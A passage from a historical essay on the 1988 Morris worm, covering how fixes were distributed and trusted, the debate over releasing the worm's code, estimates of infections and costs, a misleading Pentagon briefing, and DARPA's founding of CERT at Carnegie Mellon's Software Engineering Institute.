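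Several things may explain why Purdue's mailing list was fast. The people who joined on Thursday were already working on the worm and still had working mail. Purdue ran the list itself, so its messages avoided the slow queue at SRI that delayed the TCP-IP list. A programmer who discovered something could also tell most of the others with one message, without first finding out whom to telephone.

The list did less for people outside this circle. Spafford wrote that many administrators learned of the worm from newspapers or television, and that his list and Usenet both depended largely on the network under attack. Participants in the post-mortem meeting shared this worry and proposed emergency telephone lines connected to digital recorders, so that callers could receive patches as well as news of the network.

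### Deciding which fix to trust

Even a fix that arrived on time could be useless if the recipient could not judge it. Los Alamos had no Unix expert on site. It received conflicting information about the fixes and could not easily tell who had written them.

Experts also had trouble finding out who had written a patch. Participants in the post-mortem meeting agreed that recipients had no way to check where a fix came from or whether it contained malicious code. Mail was easy to forge, as Andy Sudduth's anonymous warning had shown, and to install the repairs, administrators had to change programs that could control the whole machine.

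Silicon Graphics, a workstation manufacturer, sent its customers a new sendmail through Usenet. Rick Spanbauer of the State University of New York at Stony Brook asked the company what prevented someone at a relay site from turning it into a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden harmful function. Millman (1988), in *virus, fix for 3000 part 05 of 05 (last)*, replied for the company that "there is nothing stopping it". He thought an attack extremely unlikely, because the attacker would need to know when the message would arrive and how many parts it had, and have a virus ready. He added that the only real protection was to remove the machine from all networks.

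Millman's list of obstacles is less reassuring than he intended, because someone who controlled a relay could have held the message back while preparing a replacement, without knowing anything in advance. None of these sources reports such tampering, but the damage to Bostic's fingerd repair shows that a message could change in transit without the system detecting it.

Bostic's patches were easier to check than a complete program in machine code. A programmer could read the line he removed from sendmail, or the new fingerd, which was less than a hundred lines long. Even his instructions for editing the machine code listed each command and the result the administrator should see. A skilled reader could therefore judge a patch on its merits, although this did not prove who had written it and helped Los Alamos very little.

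The programmers at Berkeley and MIT could check each other's identity by telephone. On Friday morning, the MIT callers offered Berkeley a directory number to call back. This would have been a sound test, since the number would reach MIT no matter who had placed the first call, but Berkeley took their word instead. Calling back was practical for two groups exchanging code, but Bostic could not have taken calls from everyone who wanted to install his patches.

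Sun Microsystems came closer to a general solution on Monday evening, 7 November, when Von Rospach (1988) posted *Internet Virus*, which contained patches that its customer support department had approved and a toll-free number for questions. Customers could now check the patches by telephone, but this was four and a half days after Bostic's first posting.

Even official instructions could contain mistakes. Smith (1988), replying under the same title, pointed out that Sun told customers to keep a copy of the old sendmail but not to remove its special privileges. The worm could not reach that copy through the network, but someone with an account on the machine might have misused it. Smith also found that the next step failed because the file was read-only and in use. Because Sun had published the instructions openly, he could correct them where the people following them could see.

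Other machines needed their own versions of the repairs. In *Pyramid's sendmail*, a customer of the manufacturer Pyramid describes trying Berkeley's patch after a Pyramid employee, Romain Kang, said it would work with a small adjustment. The patch failed, so the customer used a text editor to change the word "debug". Pyramid had promised a tape in a couple of days. By the end of November, Dan Schlitt had patched sendmail on a Celerity computer but could not find a way to patch fingerd. Wagner (1988), in *The Internet Virus*, told him he had to replace the whole program.

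A fix could also remove a feature that people needed. Bates (1988), writing from NASA's Langley Research Center in mid-November, had received only the last of the five parts of the Silicon Graphics repair. He also objected to its approach, because some people he knew had needed sendmail's debugging option to get their mail working. He wanted a version that refused debugging requests in incoming mail but kept the option for administrators.

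### Responsibility for a bad fix

Participants at the post-mortem meeting also discussed who would be legally liable if a fix caused damage. They wanted a "good samaritan exclusion", a rule to protect people who offer help in an emergency. Bostic's first sendmail patch illustrates the concern, because he wrote it overnight to help strangers and it contained a security hole.

Hutchison, in *a holiday gift from Robert "wormer" Morris*, described how this worry affected administrators. He wrote that anyone who announced a flaw and its repair took responsibility for the repair and put systems at risk if their managers were lazy or on holiday. Fixes therefore went out quietly, "and perhaps only locally". His account helps explain why some sites had not turned off sendmail's debugging option before November, even though it was already known.

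Berkeley protected itself by releasing the new fingerd with its usual statement that the software came "AS IS" and without any warranty. Bostic put the same statement above his joke repairs for the worm.

### Whether to publish the worm's code

By Saturday 5 November, subscribers to the phage list were arguing about whether to release the decompiled worm. The MIT team, which had received several private requests for its version, quickly agreed to keep it private until things had calmed down. The programmers made this decision without the university's administration.

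They planned to describe the worm's algorithms but not to release their code to the public. They knew that someone could use the description to write a new worm, but that would take far more knowledge than adding a destructive line to working code and recompiling it. Most of the other groups had reached the same conclusion, and the people at the post-mortem meeting three days later also decided against releasing their code.

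Jerry Saltzer of MIT was among those who argued forcefully that the code should eventually become public. Eichin and Rochlis do not give his reasons. They left open the possibility of releasing the code once sites had had time to install their vendors' fixes.

In his 1988 report, Spafford gave reasons for wanting the worm's code. Administrators and vendors needed to know that they had closed every hole the worm used, and reading the code might help them prepare for later attacks. He thought secrecy was well-intended but served "only as a delaying tactic". By 8 December he knew of at least 11 decompiled versions and was sure that at least ten times as many existed or were in progress.

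A delay was still useful in November because a new worm that used the same holes could have found machines to infect. Some owners of less common machines were still looking for fixes at the end of the month, and some sites stayed disconnected for more than three weeks after the attack because they doubted their security. Monitors recorded infection attempts, apparently from surviving copies of the worm, until early December.

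Withholding the C code hindered only people who could not reconstruct it. A small team at MIT had done most of that work in one night, and anyone with an infected machine could capture the worm's files. Because each host linked the worm with its own library, a capable programmer could have added a destructive routine without decompiling the worm. The protection was therefore modest from the start and became less useful as more sites installed the fixes.

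Spafford's solution was to publish the repairs and a detailed description of the worm with almost none of its code. Administrators could study the worm's methods in his paper and those by Seeley and the MIT group, which Kulawiec offered for download on 10 December, without getting a program they could run.

### The Purdue incident

A month earlier, on the evening of Wednesday 9 November, Kulawiec had offered Purdue's disassembler and its listing of the worm to the phage list. Rumours spread, and the National Computer Security Center telephoned several people at Purdue, including Spafford, to have the listing removed. Eventually someone called the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file.

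Eichin and Rochlis thought the centre had made two mistakes. It had worried about a listing that any infected site could make, when the real risk was the decompiled C code, which Purdue had not released. It had also upset people at Purdue by being heavy-handed. This mattered because participants in the centre's own meeting had recommended, a day before Kulawiec's message, that the government keep the "support and trust" of the programmers who had stopped the worm.

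The centre had some reason for caution, because a disassembled program is easier to study and alter than raw machine code, and not every reader of the list had a disassembler. The account also comes from Eichin and Rochlis, who sympathised with Purdue and give little of the centre's reasoning. But deleting one copy could not remove the copies people had already taken or the files on infected machines.

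A second release happened by accident. On Friday 4 November, before the argument about publication began, Jean Diaz of MIT sent the phage list a partly decompiled copy of the worm. The message was held for several days in a mail queue at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, so when it appeared, it looked like a breach of the agreement not to publish. Eichin and Rochlis considered it harmless, because turning the incomplete copy into a working worm would have taken about as much effort as writing one from scratch.

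The two releases led some reporters to think that a second outbreak had brought the network down again. One of them called MIT on Thursday 10 November, and Robert French of Project Athena told the reporter there had been no second outbreak.

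## How much damage the worm did, and how much was luck

The press reported that week that the worm had infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, and the figure is still repeated. Nobody made an official count, and the number began as a guess about a single university.

### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Late on Thursday evening, Jeff Schiller and MIT vice-president James Bruce told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected about 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis describe the infection rate as "a pure guess" that seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained that the estimate of 6,000 infected machines came from applying MIT's rate to the whole internet, but others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000.

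GAO traced the number to MIT and warned that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. Even so, GAO wrote in its summary that the worm "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 computers, and the abstract omits "reportedly". "Up to" also makes MIT's guess sound like a maximum, which it was not. *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988* (Toohey, 2025) still gives both numbers as fact.

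The same method produces very different totals depending on the site chosen. Paul Flaherty of Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the university's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory found it on one or two of about 200 systems.

| Site | Reported infections | Share | Total if the whole internet were the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic Research Laboratory | 1 or 2 of about 200 systems | 0.5 to 1 percent | 300 to 600 |
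| MIT | A guess of 200 out of 2,000 hosts | 10 percent | 6,000 |
| Stanford | "Most" of about 2,500 Unix machines | Over 50 percent | Over 22,000 |

The Stanford row relies on a Berkeley researcher's estimate that three-quarters of the internet's 60,000 hosts ran Unix. None of the three sites was typical. MIT, for example, had closed the sendmail hole on its main servers before the attack.

A Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network told GAO that the worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers. GAO does not name the researcher, but it was probably Clifford Stoll, who had already given the post-mortem meeting an estimate of about 1,000 infected hosts by 4 am on Thursday. The range at least drew on reports from more than one place, but it is hard to reconcile with Flaherty's message, which implies more than 1,250 infections at Stanford alone. Flaherty may have included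 machines that the worm attacked but could not enter, or the range may be too low. A total in the low thousands seems most likely, but the surviving evidence does not rule out 6,000.

### What it cost

The cost estimates vary even more. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* cites court documents that put the cost of clean-up at $200 to $53,000 per site. A slide in the National Computer Security Center's proceedings, apparently one of Stoll's, gives a total of $2 million. The Harvard researcher gave GAO a range whose high end was 100 times its low end. The trade newspaper Network World estimated the cost of downtime at $98 million.

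| Estimate | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Ames | $72,500 | The centre's own estimate, mainly staff time |
| Livermore | $100,000 | The laboratory's own estimate, mainly staff time |
| Court documents | $200 to $53,000 per site | Clean-up at individual sites |
| Post-mortem slide | $2 million in total | 10,000 people losing two days each |
| Harvard researcher | $100,000 to $10 million in total | Not stated |
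| Network World | $98 million in total | Downtime |

Only the first three rows describe losses at particular sites, and even the Livermore and NASA Ames figures are unaudited estimates. Both figures exceed the range in the court documents, perhaps because they include more than the clean-up.

The site figures are still useful for checking the totals. Livermore and NASA Ames together lost $172,500, so the Harvard researcher's minimum of $100,000 for the whole internet is too low. The $98 million estimate looks far too high, because it comes to $196,000 for each of the internet's 500 or so networks, almost twice what Livermore reported after 31 hours offline. Lost working time among ordinary users could explain some of the gap, since Livermore's figure was mostly for staff who dealt with the worm.

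The slide's estimate of $2 million lies between these extremes. It assumes, in round numbers, that 10,000 people each lost two working days valued at $100 a day. The slide does not explain where the figures for people and days came from. A few million dollars is plausible, but nobody collected the records needed to confirm it.

### The Pentagon briefing

At 5 pm on Friday 4 November, DARPA's director, Raymond Colladay, and Colonel Thomas Herrick of the Defense Communications Agency answered reporters' questions at the Pentagon. A scanning error misdates the online transcript (Department of Defense, 1988) to 11 November, but the covering memo has the correct date.

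Colladay said the worm had entered through a debugging feature in the electronic mail system. He said that experts had found a fix and sent it to all users, and that the network was now immune to "any further problem".

Engineers had known for almost a day that the worm could get in by routes other than mail. MIT had identified the fingerd attack on Thursday evening, and Keith Bostic had posted a fix for it that night. Four minutes after the briefing was due to start, Bostic made his fourth posting, which again advised administrators to rename the linker. The worm was still spreading seven and a half hours later, when the Army laboratory caught a live copy on MILNET.

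Colladay's description of the worm's behaviour was also misleading. When a reporter asked whether the worm was replicating itself, Colladay said it was "just generating files". In his memorandum to Colladay the following Tuesday, Scherlis said that replication was the worm's main activity and listed all four of its methods of attack.

The officials also understated the worm's reach. They said it had affected "several dozen installations" out of about 300. An installation could have thousands of computers, so this figure cannot be compared with the estimates of infected machines. They knew of no spread abroad, but GAO later reported infections at several overseas sites. When asked about military computers that handled pay and spare parts, Herrick said he did not believe the worm had compromised other systems. He did not mention that it had reached MILNET, which his agency ran.

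They were right on other points. The classified networks were separate, and the worm had destroyed no files that anyone knew of. Colladay was also confident that it had left no time bomb, because programmers had extracted the code and understood it. The MIT team had reached the same conclusion by noon.

The transcript does not show whether Colladay was simplifying for reporters or had outdated information. Either way, an administrator who relied on his account could have repaired sendmail and left fingerd open.

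Colladay also thought the person responsible would be very difficult to find. According to the covering memo to the Secretary of Defense, John Markoff of the New York Times was about to report that the culprit was the son of a National Computer Security Center employee.

### Time spent on the press

Participants in the post-mortem meeting complained that virtually every site had spent "an inordinate amount of time" on the news media. Nobody recorded the hours, but some of the media's demands came while the worm was still spreading. Livermore held two press conferences on Thursday, the first at 10 am Eastern time, 12 hours before Bostic posted a repair for fingerd. Staff at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics spent the rest of Thursday removing the worm and answering reporters.

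MIT coped better because Bruce and the university's news office took most of the calls. Eichin and Rochlis felt fortunate that the press had left the programmers alone on Thursday night. On Friday about ten camera crews and 25 reporters came to the noon press conference, and afterwards many of the team posed at their computers or gave short interviews. Bostic telephoned meanwhile, and the programmers cut him short. He called back later about his joke repairs and the team's affiliations, so ending the first call early probably did little harm.

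Reporters wanted something to film, but the worm produced nothing visual. Several seemed disappointed that no banks were in danger. On Saturday the Boston Herald printed a picture of some of the worm's code, to which an artist had added the perforated edges of old-fashioned printer paper. But Eichin and Rochlis wrote that most reporters asked honest questions, and Mike Muuss of the Army laboratory praised the coverage.

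Participants at the meeting recommended a single government spokesperson, partly because reporters who gathered information from many sites could repeat one another's mistakes. The history of the 6,000 figure supports that concern. But the Pentagon briefing was the closest thing to a central government account that week, and it was wrong about how the worm got in. A single spokesperson would have saved the programmers time, but would have improved accuracy only by staying in close touch with them.

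### How well the response worked

The National Computer Security Center concluded that sites had "largely purged" the worm within 48 hours. GAO and Stoll thought that most sites had removed it by Friday evening, two days after its release.

Spafford wrote that the worm disrupted normal activities and connections "for many days". Metzger (1998), in *10th anniversary of the Internet Worm*, objected to a similar claim. He recalled that Bellcore, the telephone companies' research organisation, shut down most of its network on the morning of the attack and was mostly running again that evening. Both descriptions fit some sites. Sites often took longer to regain the confidence to reconnect than to remove the worm. The Army laboratory, for example, stayed off the network for days after finding its internal network clean.

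GAO found that the worm had caused no lasting damage. The people who fought it deserve credit for cleaning it up in two days, but the files were undamaged because the worm contained no instructions to damage them.

### What a worse worm could have done

In December 1988 the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition reported to the Secretary on a review by senior officials. According to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), the department had avoided a major catastrophe because of "a few talented people" and "the specific nature of this virus". The report did not estimate how much each had contributed, but the timing of the outbreak gives some idea.

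Computer experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced worm could have erased files. If it had erased them on arrival, the response would have come too late for many of its victims. Stoll estimated that about 1,000 hosts were infected at 4 am on Thursday, nearly two hours before Bostic's first posting. If the final total was between 1,000 and 3,000, at least a third of the infections happened before anyone had published a fix. Scherlis thought the worm had infected more than 1,000 machines by midnight, which would have left even less time to respond.

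However, a worm that wrecked its hosts immediately would have had trouble spreading from them, so to do the most harm it would have had to wait. If the real worm's 12-hour timer had erased files instead of clearing part of its list of hosts, a machine infected at midnight would have been safe until noon, and an administrator who killed every copy before then would have saved the machine's data. The speed of the response would then have mattered a great deal. But the programmers did not understand the code well enough to rule out a time bomb until Friday morning, so nobody could have warned administrators of the deadline.

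Colladay told reporters that DARPA would have caught a malignant version quickly too. That depends on such a worm being as easy to notice as the real one, which people spotted because its faulty check for existing copies let it overload machines. Scherlis thought the worm's author could easily have made it harder to detect. GAO's experts said an altered version could have gone unnoticed for weeks while it changed information in people's files.

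Scherlis was more reassuring about destruction, writing that a "properly implemented and configured operating system" would have prevented the wanton destruction of users' files. Unix gives each running program the privileges of a particular user, and the system can stop it from changing files that belong to others. When the worm entered through sendmail, it usually gained only enough privileges to do moderate damage. When it entered through fingerd, it ran as "nobody", an account meant to have few privileges, at least on the MIT machine where Ron Hoffmann spotted the worm.

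This protection had two weaknesses. First, Scherlis acknowledged that the worm could have done much more damage on some poorly configured systems, and many sites had part-time managers with little security training. Second, the worm guessed passwords, and once it was running under someone's account, it could have deleted anything that person could delete. Good configuration would still have protected the system's own files and those of users with strong passwords, but people whose passwords the worm had guessed would have needed backups.

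Don Alvarez of MIT was more worried about a two-stage attack. He told the post-mortem meeting that a delayed second wave would be especially dangerous if it came as the response groups were disbanding and feeling confident. On Friday afternoon the MIT programmers were winding down and about to catch up on sleep, and the Pentagon was telling reporters that the network was immune.

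## How DARPA created the Computer Emergency Response Team

On 4 November, Raymond Colladay told reporters that the network was safe and that he had begun a DARPA study of the attack that day. According to the Department of Defense's *News Briefing by Dr Raymond S Colladay* (1988), he did not expect DARPA to be the only organisation studying it. Within ten days, officials in three groups had looked at the response and proposed a permanent centre for computer emergencies. They largely agreed on what the centre should do, but not on who should run it.

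### The eleven recommendations of 8 November

More than 75 people attended the National Computer Security Center's post-mortem meeting on Tuesday 8 November, including officials from the armed services, the CIA, the FBI and the NSA, and the programmers who had analyzed the worm. They agreed unanimously on eleven recommendations, which the center circulated six days later. The table groups them by purpose.

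| Purpose | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Collecting reports and coordinating | A central coordination centre; a central store for infection reports |
| Keeping people informed | An emergency telephone network; a single government contact for the press |
| Finding and equipping experts | A response team ready to mobilise; continued ties with the volunteer programmers; a common set of analysis tools |
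| Making fixes trustworthy | Standard procedures for checking fixes, with legal protection for the people who write them |
| Preserving evidence | A role for law enforcement agencies in planning |
| Preparing sites | Training for system operators; standard rules for backups |

The coordination centre came first on the list. Site managers needed somewhere to report problems and get solutions at any hour, though participants thought a person with a pager could cover nights. They wanted the centre to have joint support from the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that wrote security standards for unclassified government computers. The centre might later become a "national level command center" for government and private networks.

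Participants listed the response team separately because it needed different skills for each operating system. For most commercial systems, only the manufacturer had the source code and the people who understood it. No permanent staff could cover every system, so the participants wanted to decide in advance whom to call for each one.

The participants also admitted that an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not government employees, had defeated the worm, and that these scientists would help the government again only if it kept their trust. The MIT programmers used the same phrase when they concluded that "the 'old boy' network worked", as quoted in *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of computer emergency teams. The participants were therefore proposing a government centre that would depend on people the government could not order to help.

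The recommendation on training drew on a 1986 case in which a German hacker broke into several American computers and some of the operators refused to believe it.

The participants' reasoning about backups was weaker. They warned that a routine disk copy in November would have been disastrous because it would have included the worm, but the worm deleted its files from the disk once it was running in memory. A backup might have caught an infected message in the mail queue or files left by a failed attack, but it would seldom have caught a working copy.

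Only three of the eleven recommendations named the agency that should carry them out. None asked manufacturers to fix known flaws sooner or sites to install the fixes, although the worm had used a sendmail flaw that several people had reported to Berkeley long before. The participants may have found it easier to agree unanimously because the list gave them few duties.

### The National Computer Infection Action Team

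On the same day, 8 November, Scherlis and his DARPA colleague Stephen Squires sent Colladay their account of the worm and a proposal for a National Computer Infection Action Team. Scherlis was also on the programme at the post-mortem meeting, for a discussion of a government network for sharing information about malicious code, so the proposal and the ideas discussed at the meeting probably influenced each other.

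The team would coordinate the response to emergencies and encourage prevention the rest of the time, perhaps through publications. It would also check rumours of coming attacks, which the hoax of May 1988 had shown to be necessary.

It would have three levels:

- An Executive Group of officials with the rank of general or admiral would give the team enough authority to act quickly.
- An Action Group would provide day-to-day support within the government.
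- An Associates Group would consist of "elite systems programmers" from industry, government and research.

The Defense Department's agencies, the NSA, NIST, the National Science Foundation and the FBI would all have members in the top two groups. But Scherlis and Squires called the Associates the heart of the team. The Associates would do the technical work and be the main way for other programmers to reach the team.

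A formal selection each year would bring in a new set of Associates, and the appointment would be an honour for a senior programmer. Former Associates would remain available, though nobody would expect them to respond as fast. Scherlis and Squires wanted the rotation to keep the group representative of the people it served. It would also have widened the circle of programmers who knew one another, which mattered because administrators outside that circle had learned of the worm late. However, a group that changed every year would contain more strangers, and Berkeley had been wary of callers from MIT during the emergency. Scherlis and Squires did not mention pay, or how an Associate would get leave from an ordinary job in an emergency.

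A small permanent staff would maintain a list of experts and contacts, a well-known electronic mailbox and a toll-free telephone number. It would also run two computers. The first, on the internet, would hold the team's database. The second would be connected only to the first, through a protected link, and people would dial into it by modem. If the internet failed, they could still use the second machine to exchange messages and check who had sent them.

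In November, this would have let Los Alamos, for example, dial in for the sendmail repair instead of waiting until Thursday evening. The telephone network proposed at the post-mortem would have let callers receive fixes but not send anything back, while DARPA's second computer would have let at least the team's members converse. But each telephone line could serve only one caller at a time, so a machine that hundreds of sites wanted to reach would have needed many lines, or people willing to pass the fixes on.

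Scherlis and Squires concluded that any formal body had to be "at least as efficient as the current process", which was informal and open and had removed the worm quickly. They thought this would take trust, information flowing in both directions and, above all, freedom for the best technical people to work together.

The November response suggests what the condition meant in practice. The volunteers published their first sendmail repair about nine hours after the worm was first sighted, and their fingerd repair a little over a day after the first sightings. A committee of generals that had to meet before anyone could post a patch might easily have been slower. But the volunteers were much worse at delivering repairs than at writing them, as Los Alamos's 12-hour wait showed. A new centre could have improved on the old process just by passing Bostic's messages on faster.

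### DARPA turns to Carnegie Mellon

In the week after the worm, DARPA asked the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) to propose a way for experts to work together in future attacks, according to *A Technical History of the SEI* (Druffel, 2017). The SEI, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was a research centre that the Defense Department paid to bring better software methods into its weapons and other systems. Larry Druffel was its director.

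Druffel reached the agreement with DARPA's deputy director, presumably Craig Fields, who was deputy director for research. Slayton and Clarke describe it as no more than "a handshake agreement". GAO dates the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to mid-November, so DARPA seems to have made its choice within about two weeks of the attack. DARPA already sponsored the institute, which probably made it easier to start without the usual contracting.

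Druffel lists the ideas behind the agreement, as he and Scherlis remembered them:

- The centre would be a "neutral broker" outside the government, with no power to regulate anyone.
- It would rely on access to key experts and on the trust that already existed between them and DARPA.
- It would work with manufacturers to deal with flaws in their products.
- It would make agreements in advance so that people could bypass bureaucracy in an emergency.
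- Other communities would set up similar teams, and these would form a federation.

Druffel published these recollections almost 30 years later, when CERT had long been established, so the original conversation may have been less tidy than he remembered. But evidence from 1988 and 1989 supports the main points. DARPA called CERT from the start a prototype for teams in other communities, and GAO confirmed in 1989 that CERT had no authority.

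DARPA kept the outside experts and the telephone number from the plan of 8 November but dropped the Executive Group of senior officials. It also replaced "infection" with "emergency" in the name. The new word suited a broader job, since most attacks on computers came from people breaking in without a self-replicating program.

### The Defense Department's national centre

On Monday 14 November, the Defense Department's Executive After Action Assessment Team met to review the response. Diane Fountaine, the department's director of information systems, chaired the meeting. Fields represented DARPA, and Patrick Gallagher, director of the National Computer Security Center, represented the NSA. The other members were Brigadier General Phillip Bracher of the Defense Communications Agency and Irving Bialick of the Joint Staff. The team had the post-mortem's recommendations and DARPA's memorandum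 to consider.

The team wanted a national centre staffed 24 hours a day, seven days a week. According to the Department of Defense, it could be part of an existing government operations centre. It would keep procedures for recalling key people in an emergency and for alerting network operators and investigators, and its staff could go to senior decision-makers if necessary. The centre would also be the only contact for the press and would keep an archive.

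One of the centre's duties would be to "authenticate source of corrections", or confirm who had issued a patch. This addressed a complaint from Los Alamos, whose staff had been unable to tell who had written the fixes they received. The team did not explain how the centre would confirm the source. A handful of sites could have called a known telephone number, but thousands of administrators would have needed something quicker.

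The National Computer Security Center and NIST were to design the national centre, with technical help from DARPA. The team also wrote that the prototype centre the SEI was starting for DARPA "should be the design model". Fields had therefore agreed to a supporting role for DARPA, and Gallagher had agreed to lead, with NIST, a project modelled on DARPA's centre. The members approved the report by telephone on 18 November, before the prototype had taken its first call.

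The team also found gaps that a new centre could not fill. It asked for an assessment of the weaknesses in all major networked systems. It also wanted the department to state more clearly who was responsible for security on ARPANET and the Defense Data Network, the family of military networks that included MILNET.

A stamp on the covering memorandum suggests that the report reached the Defense Secretary's office on 5 December. CERT opened the next day.

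### The announcement

The sources give three dates for the announcement of CERT. Slayton and Clarke put it on 6 December and say the first call came that night. Druffel says the centre began operating on 6 December but DARPA announced it on the 12th, with the first call a few hours later. A copy of the press release, in which DARPA (1988) said it was announcing the team's establishment "today", is headed 13 December. But the accompanying list of answers for reporters, DARPA's *Questions and Answers* (1988), is dated 6 December. The earliest date seems the most likely, and the others may come from a later release of the same text.

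DARPA said CERT would serve researchers who used the internet. During an emergency, it would put experts in touch with one another, affected users and the government. At other times, it would help people find and repair security flaws. The team was to be this wider community of experts, and the office in Pittsburgh, its Coordination Center (CERT/CC), would support their work.

DARPA said it had not hired a team to do everything because there were too many kinds of computers and networks for any one organisation to keep enough experts on staff. It compared the problem to biological viruses, against which solutions "must come from an organized community response of experts". Participants in the post-mortem had made much the same argument for a response team whose membership would depend on which system was under attack.

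The press release also gave the National Computer Security Center and NIST "a leading role" in creating similar teams elsewhere. DARPA thus presented CERT as the first of many teams and left the national effort to the agencies with a legal claim to it.

Two weeks after CERT opened, officials were still discussing the national centre by letter. On 20 December, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wrote to Commerce Secretary William Verity to ask for his personal support (Department of Defense, 1988). Carlucci had told the National Computer Security Center to be ready to work with NIST on a central coordination centre and on publishing the lessons of the attack. He did not mention CERT in the letter, though the enclosed report described the prototype.

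Carlucci also wrote that month to Attorney General Richard Thornburgh, saying that the Justice Department and the FBI would need to help decide what investigative and legislative guidelines the centre should follow (Department of Defense, 1988). CERT had started without waiting for these decisions.

### How the four designs compared

| | Post-mortem's centre | DARPA's proposed team | Defense Department's national centre | CERT as DARPA announced it |
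|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | NIST and the NSA | Senior officials from several agencies, with a small staff | The National Computer Security Center and NIST, with help from DARPA | The SEI, for DARPA |
| Whom it would serve | Site managers, and perhaps later all government and private networks | Defence and research users, starting with the internet | Unclassified systems nationwide, with procedures for classified ones to follow | Researchers on the internet |
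| Hours | 24-hour service, possibly by pager at night | Not stated | Staff on duty at all times | Not stated; 24 hours a day under its charter |
| Authority | Not stated | An Executive Group that could authorise a fast response | Access to senior decision-makers | None over sites or manufacturers |
| Experts | A separate response team and the volunteer network | Programmers serving one-year terms | Contacts in industry and universities | A network of outside experts |

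All four designs had a central point of contact and relied on experts who worked elsewhere. They differed most clearly in who would be in charge and how close the centre would be to the government.

The row on authority shows a smaller difference than the phrase "national centre" suggests. Nobody proposed a body that could order a university to install a patch or a manufacturer to write one. DARPA's Executive Group and the Defense Department's senior decision-makers could have given orders to military networks and their own agencies, but not to Stanford or Sun Microsystems. Such orders would have been useful on 3 November, when the Defense Communications Agency took six and a half hours to close the mailbridges.

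### Which agency had the right to act

The Computer Security Act of 1987 had divided responsibility for the government's computers. According to GAO, NIST developed security standards and guidelines for unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA. The NSA was responsible for classified information. The National Computer Security Center warned that any action on the eleven recommendations had to respect this law, and that the recommendations "clearly fall into both areas". This is why the post-mortem's participants and the after-action team both wanted two agencies to share one centre.

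But this division of responsibility did not fit the worm very well. ARPANET and MILNET were both unclassified, so they fell outside the NSA's main responsibility. NIST was responsible for federal systems, but many infected machines belonged to universities. A workstation that Stanford had bought for its own researchers, for example, would normally have fallen outside both agencies' duties. NIST also wrote standards, which is very different work from responding to emergencies at any hour.

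The law had not given DARPA the job either, but DARPA paid for ARPANET and knew the researchers who used it. Scherlis and Squires had said that this relationship enabled their office to connect groups while the worm was spreading. Creating a centre for its own research community and calling it a prototype allowed DARPA to act without claiming responsibility for the whole country. The institute in Pittsburgh also gave it a way to act outside the government.

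Druffel names the National Computer Security Center, NIST, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Secret Service among the agencies whose officials helped plan CERT. The agencies still duplicated some work. According to GAO, NIST and the National Computer Security Center had each arranged a system for communicating if the internet's electronic mail failed, and DARPA had proposed a third in its memorandum.

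### The case for a body that programmers trusted

An emergency centre relies on people to report their problems. An administrator who reports a break-in admits that the site's defences failed, and may reveal a flaw that other attackers could use. Scherlis and Squires had warned that discussing such things required "a high level of trust and respect for privacy". A university could reasonably hesitate to send this information to an agency that might pass it to investigators.

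The National Computer Security Center was badly placed to win that trust. It belonged to the NSA, and it had already upset people at Purdue by pressing them to delete their listing of the worm.

Neutrality also helped the team work with manufacturers. Several companies could be selling products with the same flaw, since many had based theirs on Berkeley's code. None would want to give a competitor details of flaws in its products, but the team's office was at a university institute and did not compete with them.

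CERT's founders were careful not to threaten the programmers' existing working arrangement. DeHart (1989), announcing the centre's services to Usenet readers in June 1989, wrote that its mission was "to supplement existing mechanisms" that experts had organised informally. Supplementing these mechanisms also made the centre cheaper to start. The institute opened CERT/CC with one staff member, an administrative assistant and three part-time helpers from its computing department.

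Slayton and Clarke point out a weakness in the argument from trust. Most of the people who first ran CERT/CC had not belonged to the network that stopped the worm, and some had no experience in computer security, so callers could not count on knowing them personally. CERT could rely on DARPA's reputation at first, but people would keep calling only if the new office proved useful and discreet.

### The case for a national centre with authority

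Within weeks of the worm, it became plain that a trusted adviser could tell sites about a flaw but could not make them fix it. GAO reports that in November and December 1988 intruders broke into several internet sites, including Livermore and the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation. They used a flaw in ftpd, the Unix program that transferred files between hosts, then added accounts and changed system programs so that they could return after the flaw was fixed.

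Berkeley had sent out a fix in October. Mitre installed it on many of its computers but missed the one the intruders entered. Livermore installed it on the machines that ran Berkeley's Unix, but the manufacturer of its other computers had not supplied a fix, and Livermore did not have the source code it needed to write one. In both cases people knew about the flaw and how to correct it. A better warning might have helped Mitre find the machine it had missed, but Livermore needed someone who could press the manufacturer for a fix.

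Pressure would not have solved everything. Officials at one large manufacturer told GAO that it sold three or four types of computer, each with several versions of Unix, so a single flaw could require about 12 different patches. The company had to test each patch to make sure it did not open a new security hole. Sending it to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars, and the company did not know who all its customers were because contractors had resold some of the machines. Some sites did not know who managed their own computers, so an order to repair every machine in a week would have failed there, regardless of who issued it.

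A national centre could also have served people whom DARPA's prototype left out, since CERT was for researchers on the internet. CERT's staff expected to depend on DARPA's money for three to five years, until users valued the service enough for the staff to find another source of funding. A government centre with its own budget would have had more secure funding, though Congress could have cut it.

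In Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the institute's magazine, Scherlis compared CERT to a fire department, which people notice when it responds to a fire but which does more good in the long run through prevention. Fire departments usually have enforceable building rules to help them prevent fires, whereas administrators were free to ignore any advice CERT published on passwords and patches.

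For the first year, DARPA had the better case. In November 1988 the most urgent need was for a telephone number and a list of people to call, and an office without legal powers could supply both. The break-ins at Mitre and Livermore came from a longer-term problem, the failure to repair known flaws, and advice alone was less likely to be enough to solve it. CERT's founding did not rule out giving that job to another organization.

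### GAO's missing focal point

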